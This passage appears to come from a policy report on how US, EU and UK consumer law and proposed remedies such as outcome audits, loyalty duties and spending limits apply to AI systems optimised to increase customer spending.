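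No court has ruled on systems quite like these, so the verdicts here are predictions. "Hard to prove" means the test could cover the system, but the evidence needed is hard to get.

| System | US unfairness test | US abusive test | UCPD general clause | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: discount reminder | Missed: the customer could have ignored it | Missed: the shop sells no financial product | Missed: a true, unhurried offer leaves an informed choice | Missed: it uses no manipulative technique, and running short before payday is hardly a "specific economic situation" |
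| B: sponsored assistant | Missed: the shopper could have bought the cheaper item | Missed: the shop sells no financial product | Hard to prove: transcripts must show that the assistant slanted its comparisons | Hard to prove: the losses are significant only if added up across shoppers |
| C: loan when the account runs short | Hard to prove: borrowers must have had no reason to expect the renewals | Hard to prove: the lender must have exploited an inability to protect oneself | Hard to prove: the offer must have impaired an informed decision | Hard to prove: the borrower's situation must qualify and the harm must be significant |
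| D: bonus when the customer may stop | Hard to prove: addiction must have made the losses unavoidable | Missed: a bet is not a financial product | Hard to prove: the company must have been able to foresee the effect on a vulnerable group | Hard to prove: addiction must count as a disability, or debts as an economic situation |
| E: long cancellation | Caught: the company built the obstacle | Missed, unless the subscription is to a financial product | Caught: needless obstacles distort the decision to leave | Hard to prove: the fees must add up to significant harm |

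Only E clearly fails any of the tests, although several of the philosophers' definitions of manipulation fitted it poorly. An investigator can count E's cancellation pages and find out how many people gave up on each one. The other systems put no such obstacle in the customer's way.

Narrower rules fill some of the gaps. In the UK, for example, lenders must check whether borrowers can afford to repay, and betting companies must follow the Gambling Commission's licence conditions. But A and B sell ordinary goods, and no equivalent rules protect their buyers' finances.

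### True offers that people could refuse

The late-night discount passes the US tests because it misleads nobody and anyone can delete it. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes how the law forbids sellers to deceive but expects buyers to look after their own interests, a principle that has changed little across centuries and countries.

That principle suits a customer who considers one offer at a time. A spending optimizer keeps sending offers and learns when people are least likely to refuse. Someone who gets 60 offers a year and turns down 95% of them still buys three times. They could have avoided each purchase, so none of the three counts as unavoidable harm. They could also have unsubscribed, but naive consumers see no need to.

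The AI Act has a similar gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the Act's rules on manipulation and transparency do not cover statements that are accurate but misleading. The slanted book descriptions in the e-book experiment are an example.

Some of these supposed harms, however, are free choices. In the invented retailer example, 3,100 of every 100,000 people who received the late-night message bought something, and 186 of them went overdrawn. The other 2,914 (94% of buyers) used a discount without going overdrawn, and banning the message would take that discount away from all of them. This argument is weaker for C and D, whose software selects people because it predicts they will run short of money or stop betting.

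In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends mild dark patterns, such as a warning that a purchase is "unprotected" next to an offer of insurance. Dickinson calls them "annoying, but safely navigable" and expects annoyed customers to shop elsewhere. But in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance without a comparable rise in anger, and customers who aren't annoyed don't have that reason to shop elsewhere.

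### A weakness that lasts an evening

The extra protections in the UCPD and the AI Act mainly cover people who belong to a recognised group. A normally careful person who is exhausted one evening does not belong to such a group, and may be careful again two days later.

Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, recommend banning personalised advertising that exploits such temporary weaknesses. Apple, Temu and TikTok were among the companies that supported their project, but they are not responsible for its conclusions. Busch and colleagues are more cautious about banning personalised prices. They doubt that sellers could recognise vulnerable adults in practice, and would limit any ban to minors.

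In *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, Goanta (2026) opposes basing the law on temporary weaknesses. If everyone online is vulnerable, the word no longer singles out children, people with addictions and others who always need more protection. Companies could not tell what the law required if their duties changed from customer to customer, and courts in different countries would disagree about who counts as vulnerable. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* argues, more optimistically, that lawsuits could clarify what the AI Act means by vulnerability.

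Legal uncertainty can discourage useful offers as well as harmful ones. Moving the retailer's message from Saturday morning to late at night brings in 700 extra sales, worth $7,000 at $10 each. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million fine costs $10,000 on average, so a cautious retailer would drop the message even if it was probably lawful.

Goanta also objects that profiling is too unreliable to decide anyone's legal rights. That is a good reason not to give each customer a vulnerability score, but the retailer's software showed only that messages sent at a certain hour sold more, without identifying who was tired. An authority could also use average results to assess that hour. Goanta would rather build on *Compass Banca*, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have biases. An authority might argue from that ruling that the average consumer is less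 careful at midnight, but no court has decided the point.

Data law may already protect some people in system D. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by the data policy think tank CIPL, notes that the Court of Justice has extended the strictest data protection to information from which a company can infer a sensitive fact, such as a health condition. Betting records that reveal an addiction could therefore qualify.

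### Software that learned the tactic by itself

No one at the retailer decided to target people who were running out of money. That helps the company wherever the legal test depends on what it knew or intended, as it does under the UCPD's rule on exploiting misfortune. *Beyond Accuracy* reads the word "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban on manipulation as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose.

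The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices give that word a broader meaning, but they also state that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them brings the act's highest fines. A company could cite that passage in its defence.

The gap is smaller under the US unfairness test and the UCPD's general clause, since neither requires intent. But in the United States, intent can still affect whether customers get their money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting refunds through the courts. For a practice that is unfair but breaks no specific rule, the FTC now has to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show if software chose when to send a message by counting sales.

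Dickinson argues that courts already know how to deal with opaque technology. If an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, a court can presume that the defendant was careless and make the defendant prove otherwise. One court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault. But this reasoning is harder to apply to overdrafts, because people go overdrawn for many reasons, whereas a car that accelerates by itself has obviously malfunctioned.

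### Purchases that buyers still endorse

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most of the persuaded shoppers who had kept their book still kept it after learning which titles were sponsored. A satisfied customer's testimony is weak evidence of injury, and the FTC has said that it does not aim to second-guess consumers' decisions.

For novels, that restraint seems right. A regulator who overruled contented readers would be replacing their taste with its own.

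Customers' satisfaction is good evidence only about things they can judge. An investor whom a chatbot steered to the worse of two index funds would see only that fund's returns, and might be content. Loans and insurance pose the same problem, because a customer rarely learns what the rejected offer would have cost. The US test for abusive practices could cover a chatbot that compares loans and favours the lender that pays it, if borrowers reasonably relied on the chatbot to act in their interests. The unfairness test can also cover harm that a customer hasn't noticed, but someone else then has to discover it.

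A customer's feelings towards a chatbot can also affect whether they approve of a purchase. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that emotional manipulation gives chatbots an unusual power to distort what consumers do. Someone who buys an upgrade because an AI companion pleaded for it may sincerely defend the purchase, and it would be hard to tell whether the pleading impaired their decision or they simply enjoy the app.

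### A different pitch for every customer

A chatbot may word every pitch differently, so a court may not have a single message to examine as it does with a television advertisement. The law professor Lauren Willis says in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) that a company can now divide consumers up and deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways". Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant quoted in the same article, expects courts to rely more on consumer surveys as audiences shrink, and to take some time to understand how companies divide consumers.

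Suppose a chatbot talks to a million customers and misleads 2% of them, or 20,000 people. An investigator who reads 200 transcripts will find about four misleading ones, probably in four different wordings. The company can call each of them an isolated mistake. Customers who want to sue as a group have a similar problem, because they usually have to show that the company treated them alike.

Separate chatbot conversations may still share a slant. Salvi and colleagues found one across their transcripts by counting the words that the chatbots wrote about each book. A court could treat that slant as the practice, whatever the wording of any single reply. The definitions in existing law are probably wide enough to cover it, and *The Perfect Match?* (2025) argues that the UCPD could apply when companies use profiling to influence decisions. But an investigator needs thousands of transcripts to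 find such a pattern, and the company holds them.

Albert and colleagues argue that the flaw goes deeper, because the UCPD addresses influences on particular decisions, while the harm comes from services whose whole design puts the company's interests above the user's. That description fits a system optimized to increase spending fairly well. It is less clear how a judge would decide that an entire service was "hostile", since every shop is designed to sell.

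### £4 a month from two million people

Suppose a company's software gets 2 million customers to spend an average of £4 a month more than they otherwise would. That comes to £96 million a year, but only £48 per customer. The next table shows how the money would count under each test if the same thing happened where that test applies.

| Test | How it counts the loss | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
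| US unfairness | £96 million, because small losses to many people can be substantial | The FTC; customers can sue only under other laws, mainly those of the states |
| US abusive practices | It requires no particular loss, but covers only financial products | The CFPB and state attorneys general |
| UCPD | It requires no loss, only a distorted decision | National authorities, consumer organisations and customers |
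| UK unfair practices law | It requires no loss, only a distorted decision | Mainly the CMA; customers themselves for some misleading or aggressive practices |
| AI Act: manipulation | Perhaps £96 million, because harm to a group counts | National market surveillance authorities, on their own initiative or after a complaint |
| AI Act: exploiting vulnerability | Probably £48, because the harm must fall on a person | National market surveillance authorities, on their own initiative or after a complaint |

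Each authority would still have to prove the other parts of its test. Whether the AI Act's manipulation ban covers the full £96 million depends on how courts interpret "significant harm". The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists cumulative effects and scale among the factors to consider, which supports adding the losses together. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper about medical chatbots, suggests in passing that even minor manipulation may meet the threshold in finance, but it cites no decision to support this. The Commission prefers a narrow reading, which weighs against this view.

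Hardly any customer would sue over £48. If one in a hundred sued and won, the company would pay back £960,000 and keep more than £95 million. Group claims help in some places. EU consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people at once, and American customers can bring class actions unless their contracts require individual arbitration. In England, class actions that include people without their having to sign up are largely limited to breaches of competition law.

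The £96 million is extra spending, and customers lose only the part that exceeds what their purchases are worth to them. If they value what they bought at £3 for every £4 they spent, they have lost £24 million, or £12 each. The average can also hide serious harm. If four customers in five spend nothing extra and the fifth spends an extra £20 a month, then 400,000 people each spend an extra £240 a year, which could matter a great deal to someone already in debt. A company that tests its software on random groups learns the average effect but not which customers account for it.

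A regulator with good evidence can recover money for consumers even when each has lost only a small amount. Amazon's refunds to Prime customers, for example, averaged at most about $43 each.

Losses spread across companies are much harder to deal with. If twelve companies each extract £4 a month from the same household, the household spends an extra £576 a year, but each company can truthfully say that its share is £48. The unfairness test applies to a practice and the AI Act to an AI system, so neither covers the combined effect on a household's budget. An authority can regulate a whole industry, as the FTC did with its rule on harsh loan terms, but the twelve companies may be in different industries. They may also be competing for the same money, so if one stopped, the others might take its share.

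### When sellers steer the customer's own AI agent

Existing tests are based on how a practice would affect a person. If an AI agent reads the product pages and makes the purchase, the person may never see the claims that swayed the agent. Canal Aruoba asks whether the reasonable consumer is "still the decision maker".

In Affonso's simulated marketplace, consumers' gains fell by 37.1% when the platform and the sellers both learned to exploit an agent's biases. Gains fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned, gains rose by 9.6% because the better sellers were able to invest more in their descriptions. Adding these two effects would predict a loss of 17.4%, less than half the actual loss.

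It would be difficult to hold anyone responsible for this loss. Competition law generally targets coordination between companies, and these companies never communicated. The sellers' descriptions could all be true. The platform could disclose that sellers pay for their positions, and the agent would still favour whatever came first.

The simulation also suggests two ways to reduce the harm. When Affonso held the platform's ranking rule fixed, the sellers' tactics helped consumers as long as quality had at least a one-third weight in the ranking. They did harm only when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers bid, so an authority could concentrate on the ranking rule. The agent's developer could also remove much of the problem without a new law by correcting the agent's preference for certain positions in the list, which was enough by itself to cause about four-fifths of the loss.

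The professors interviewed by Bloomberg Law disagree about whether consumers can rely on such agents. Mark Bartholomew thinks the agents could help people avoid tricks such as prices ending in 99 cents. Willis expects businesses to win any technological contest and doesn't think consumers should have to get software to defend themselves.

### Is the problem the law or its enforcement?

Half of the twenty verdicts in the first table are "hard to prove", which gives some support to people who say the law is adequate and authorities should enforce it. Dickinson, among the firmest of them, argues that fraud law, the FTC Act and state consumer laws already cover deceptive designs, and that a statute written for one technology soon becomes outdated. Such a statute may also protect large companies from competition, because they have the most influence over how legislators write it.

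European authorities have used general rules against new designs. Busch and colleagues report that in March 2024 the Italian consumer authority fined TikTok over addictive features, which it treated as aggressive practices under the UCPD. A network of European authorities has also acted against Temu for making people spin a "fortune wheel" before they could enter the shop. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Fairness Act cites an official review that found the existing consumer directives still relevant and necessary, but also found gaps and legal uncertainty.

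The network has also set out principles against games that depend on vulnerable players' overspending. But Busch and colleagues point out that the network's interpretation of the law is untested in court and that some game companies dispute parts of it. The AI Act has a different enforcement problem. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision under the Act as "highly fragmented and decentralized".

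Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2025) argue in *A Rights-Based Digital Fairness Act* that better enforcement would not be enough. They write for EDRi, a digital rights network that campaigns for stricter rules. The official review found that high burdens of proof and legal uncertainty discourage authorities and private claimants from bringing cases. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat argue that companies can exploit this uncertainty and the delays because legislators never designed the rules for systems that keep adapting to each user.

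Enforcement and law are hard to separate here because the law decides who has to prove that a decision was distorted and which records a company must hand over. An authority may fail to prove its case against system C because it has too few investigators, or because the law makes it prove something only the lender can know.

The two problems are easier to separate if we imagine an authority with perfect evidence. Such an authority could read all the records of A, the late-night retailer, match them with bank data and prove by experiment that moving the message from Saturday to late night caused 162 extra overdrafts per 100,000 messages. It would probably still lose against A under the US unfairness test, because the discount was genuine and every customer could have ignored it. With equally good evidence about C and D, it would have a real chance of winning.

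## What kind of test could catch these harms?

Even perfect evidence would probably not win a US case against the late-night retailer. An authority would have a better chance under a test that started from the overdrafts, or from the company's decision to build software that optimised only for sales. UK financial regulation already contains parts of such a test.

### The Consumer Duty

Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* describes this as a higher standard than the older requirements to treat customers fairly and inform them clearly. Three rules explain what the duty requires. System C, the lending app that makes an offer when an account is about to run short, illustrates the scope of each rule.

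The first requirement is that firms act in *good faith*. A firm breaches it by seeking to exploit customers' biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate effects and undervalue later ones, an FCA example close to what economists call present bias. The FCA's other examples include using machine learning in ways that could harm consumers and exploiting biases when people are in difficult or stressful situations. But good faith depends largely on intent, so a lender could reply that it never sought to exploit anyone and that its software found the tactic by measuring how many loans resulted.

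The second rule, to *avoid causing foreseeable harm*, makes that reply much weaker. Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm could have predicted it from what it knew or should have known. The FCA also expects every firm to collect enough information to avoid causing such harm, so a lender can't protect itself by declining to record what happens to borrowers. A lender whose model predicts who will renew a loan five times would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the renewals.

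The third rule, to *support customers' financial objectives*, requires much less than protecting their financial wellbeing. When a firm sells a product without advice, it can usually assume that the customer's objective is to use and enjoy that product. A borrower's objective is then to have the loan, even if they also hope to be out of debt by summer. The duty also doesn't generally make lenders responsible for what people buy with borrowed money. A buy-now-pay-later lender, for example, has to consider the harms of borrowing but not whether the purchase was wise.

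The duty also requires firms to monitor what happens to their customers, look for groups that fare worse than others, and fix the causes. The board has to approve an assessment at least once a year, and the FCA can demand the data behind it. The FCA suggests that firms ask whether they analyse outcomes in as much detail as they use to target sales. By that standard, a lender that divides its customers into 500 groups to decide who gets an offer would check missed payments in the same 500 groups.

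The FCA's guidance on staff pay could extend to software. The FCA considers that a firm is unlikely to be able to act in good faith if its staff incentives are likely to harm customers. It wrote this about employees, but a model rewarded for every renewal has much the same incentive as a salesperson on commission.

### What the FCA has found so far

In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms monitor consumer outcomes. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), the better firms defined a good outcome for each product, linked it to measurable signs of harm and acted when a measure crossed a threshold. Many others relied on indicators that changed only after the harm had happened. Firms often had little evidence for their thresholds, and some couldn't explain why a measure indicated harm. Firms seldom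 tested properly whether their fixes had worked, and boards tended to read the reports without challenging them.

These weaknesses matter because a badly chosen threshold can make monitoring useless, as it did at Sky Betting and Gaming. The reviews impose no penalties. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026) reports that the FCA described the examples in a companion review of product design as help for firms rather than new requirements. The reviews show how firms measure outcomes, but they do not show that the duty has improved those outcomes.

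The FCA's 2026 work on AI deals more directly with spending optimizers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, warns that an assistant may appear neutral while its owner optimizes it for "engagement, conversion or revenue". Such an assistant could learn which prompts and obstacles work best on each customer and adapt them during the conversation. The review finds that the Consumer Duty works well while AI helps people make decisions, but becomes harder to apply once software acts continuously on its own, because customers may be worse off before they notice.

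A second problem is that some of the most influential software lies outside the FCA's remit. About 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to Mills, but the usual routes to compensation don't cover it. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review the limits of its remit within three to six months and leave the Consumer Duty unchanged.

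In October the FCA published examples of good and poor uses of AI, after a parliamentary committee asked for practical guidance. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers among its three main subjects and predicts that closer supervision will follow. A month later the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out its expectations for AI agents, addressing technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible when they use an agent.

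### A rule about the objective

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule that dealt instead with the software's purpose, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule aimed to prevent firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors.

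Consider a trading app that earns money on each trade and trains its notifications to increase the number of trades. The proposal would have taken the firm through these steps:

1. Identify the notification software as covered, because it predicts or guides what investors do.
2. Evaluate whether the software takes the firm's own interests into account. Here it does, because more trades bring in more revenue.
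3. Determine whether this puts the firm's interests ahead of the investors'.
4. If so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough. The SEC also would not have had to show that a notification was misleading or that a particular investor lost money. Cases against honest, well-timed offers tend to fail on those two points.

Industry groups objected to the rule's breadth. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade body, said it would impose "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* describes a definition of covered technology that included algorithms, models and any "similar method or process". The objection had substance, because that definition could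 include a spreadsheet.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (Swan and Appelman, 2025) explains that the SEC would have to issue a new proposal if it wanted to return to the subject. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how well it would have worked.

The test would have been awkward to apply outside finance. An investment adviser already has a duty to put clients' interests first, so it makes sense to ask whether the adviser's software puts the firm's interests ahead of theirs. A shoe shop has no such duty to its customers, and all its sales software is meant to serve the shop's interests. A narrower rule could cover only advisers, lenders and betting companies, and only software that selects, times or words offers for individuals.

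Even then, a company could satisfy the rule with a respectable objective that led to the same behaviour. A lender might replace "loans taken" with "long-term customer value" and find that the most valuable customers were still the ones who kept renewing. An authority has to look at what happens to the customers to detect that.

### An audit with a comparison group

An outcome audit would measure harm the way companies already measure uplift. Before the software acts, an auditor would randomly place some customers in a comparison group. They could buy, borrow or bet on the same terms as everyone else and would receive the same number of offers, but at a standard time and in standard words. For system E, they would get the short cancellation process. After six months, the auditor would compare overdrafts, missed payments and refunds in the two groups, and survey a sample of each about purchases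 they regretted. The comparison has to include customers who bought nothing, because the software may attract different kinds of buyers.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* is the share of the comparison group that goes overdrawn and *p₂* is the share of the optimized group. The 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose 10% of the comparison group goes overdrawn within six months.

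| Share overdrawn in the optimized group | Extra people overdrawn per 100,000 | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| 11% | 1,000 | 14,700 |
| 10.5% | 500 | 57,800 |
| 10.1% | 100 | 1.4 million |

An audit should cover months of offers rather than a single message, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of customers needed to detect it. The late-night discount added 162 overdrafts per 100,000 messages compared with the Saturday one. If 3% of customers go overdrawn in an ordinary week anyway, detecting the effect of one message would take about 179,000 people in each group. After one message a week for six months, the increase could reach 4.2 percentage points, and fewer than 1,000 people in each group would be enough. That assumes every extra overdraft falls on a different customer who would otherwise have stayed in credit. In practice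 some people would go overdrawn repeatedly, so the audit would need several times that number.

The cost to a large company could be small. A retailer with a million customers could put 2% of them in the comparison group and still detect a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the share who are overdrawn, or roughly 6,000 extra people. If late-night timing earns an extra $7,000 per 100,000 messages, sending a million people one message a week for 26 weeks would earn an extra $1.82 million. The comparison group would cost the retailer $36,400 of that, plus the auditor's fee. A shop with 2,000 customers could detect only very large effects and should be exempt.

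Whether such an audit could be trusted would depend on three details. An auditor who tests four outcomes at the 5% level has up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor has to choose the main outcome in advance. Audits of loans need to run for at least a year, because the harm to UK payday borrowers appeared late. A finding of "no significant difference" may mean only that the audit was too small to detect one. With 1,000 people in each group, it could miss an increase of 2.6 percentage points, or 26,000 people in every million. An authority should therefore look at the largest harm that the results can't rule out.

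### Who would need the data?

The retailer knows who received which message and who asked for a refund, but banks hold the overdraft records and credit reference agencies hold the records of missed payments. An independent auditor or regulator would have to link these records. The retailer could send the auditor a list of customers and the group each was in, the banks could supply the overdraft records, and the auditor could publish only the totals. The retailer would not see anyone's bank balance, and the banks would not learn what anyone bought.

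Such matching is feasible, since Gathergood and colleagues followed payday loan applicants through their credit records. But it intrudes on people who were only shopping, and it would probably need a law requiring the auditor to use the records only for this test and delete them afterwards. Asking for consent would be less intrusive. If the auditor asked before assigning people to groups, the two groups would still be comparable, although people in financial trouble might be less willing to take part.

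A regulator with access to several companies' audits could also find harms too small for any one company to detect. If twelve companies each raised the share of people overdrawn by 0.1 percentage points, each would need about 1.4 million customers per group to detect the effect alone. If the effects were similar and the companies pooled their results, each would need only about 118,000 per group. The pooled result would estimate the average effect of a single company. To measure the combined effect of all twelve, the regulator would have to assign some customers to the comparison group at every company at once.

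The next table compares the three approaches on the five example systems, assuming lawmakers extend the objective rule and the audit beyond finance.

| System | Consumer Duty | Rule on the objective | Outcome audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: discount reminder | Doesn't cover an ordinary shop | Too broad, since all sales software serves the shop | Could catch extra overdrafts |
| B: sponsored assistant | Doesn't cover an ordinary shop | Could catch the conflict created by the sponsor's payment | Weak, since small overpayments rarely cause overdrafts |
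| C: loan when the account runs short | Covers it | Could catch a reward for renewals | Could catch missed payments, after a year |
| D: bonus when the customer may stop | Doesn't cover betting | Could catch a reward for further bets | Could catch missed payments and overdrafts |
| E: long cancellation | Covers it only for financial products | Could catch a reward for failed cancellations | Could catch fees for unused services |

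### Loyalty for AI advisers

The audit is weakest on B because a shopper who overpays by a few euros seldom ends up in debt. A duty of loyalty fits B better. It would require an AI adviser to put the user's interests ahead of those of sponsors or the company that runs it. The Consumer Duty expressly does not create such a duty where none already exists. Zac and Gal think proposals to impose one on AI intermediaries deserve serious consideration, along with limits on steering people towards higher prices. In the index fund experiment, whether the chatbot helped or harmed investors depended on which provider its instructions favoured.

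An auditor could test an assistant's loyalty without customer data by asking it the same question many times and changing only which product is sponsored. A loyal assistant's recommendations would stay the same. The flight-booking tests used similar methods. Tone is harder to check, but Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing with moderate accuracy. That is accurate enough to select transcripts for a person to read, but not to decide a case.

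Sponsors help to pay for free assistants. If a loyalty duty led companies to charge users instead, people with little money might lose access to advice that was biased but still better than none.

### Limits, checks and pauses

Spending limits that people set in advance respect their own plans, and some people, including many of the Indiana payday borrowers, clearly want this kind of help. But naive consumers see no need for a limit, and a limit does little if people can raise it as soon as they want to spend more, so increases should take effect only after a delay. Banks are a better place to set limits than a single betting company, whose limit doesn't apply to its competitors. Mills suggests that an independent AI agent could filter out manipulative prompts and counteract its owner's biases, although sellers can learn an agent's biases too, as Affonso's simulation illustrates.

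Affordability checks don't depend on people's self-knowledge. The evidence for them is only suggestive, because the UK introduced them at about the same time as its other payday lending rules. They would be easy to require for System C because the lender already reads the account, but they would be far too intrusive for a shop selling a $100 jacket.

A cooling-off period helps if people see a purchase differently later. Some of the e-book readers changed their minds within minutes, once they learned which books were sponsored, so information may matter as much as time. In Balzer and Young's model, however, companies can respond to a cooling-off rule by making contracts worse. A cooling-off period also does little for someone who has already spent a loan and nothing for someone who has lost a bet. For loans and bets, the pause has to come before the customer commits, as in the "positive friction"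 that the FCA recommends for complex, high-risk products.

Banning the use of distress signals in targeting would deal directly with D and the worst version of C. The best evidence is the Australian trial of opting out of bookmakers' messages, although it tested all direct messages rather than targeted ones. The ban could allow a company to use these signals to withhold an offer, but never to send one. It would miss the late-night retailer, whose software used only the hour and a count of sales. An outcome audit would catch that case because it doesn't depend on which data the software used.

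### Credit, gaming and paternalism

If missed payments count against lenders, their easiest response is to refuse anyone who might miss one. Some of those people would then bounce a rent payment, and Allcott and colleagues' model suggests that many borrowers are better off with access to loans. The audit can avoid much of this problem by testing the marketing rather than the lending. People in the comparison group could still apply for a loan under the same approval rules, but the app would not approach them when it predicted a shortfall. The auditor should also count bounced rent and utility payments, so that the results include the benefit of loans that prevent them.

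Companies would adapt to whatever the auditor measured. Software penalized for overdrafts might learn to push people onto credit cards, or to delay the harm until after the test ends. A company could also make its system look better by giving the comparison group worse service. The auditor should therefore choose the groups, specify how the company treats them, measure total debt as well as overdrafts, and check on some customers again after the announced end date. Even then, the audit would miss informal borrowing, such as when a customer borrows from a sister to cover the rent.

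An audit is less open to the charge of paternalism than a ban, because nobody in either group loses the right to buy anything. The auditor measures events that most people want to avoid and asks customers what they regret. Some customers will still think the discount was worth an overdraft, and they may be right. An audit could establish how many extra overdrafts the late-night message causes, but legislators or regulators would still have to decide how many are acceptable.
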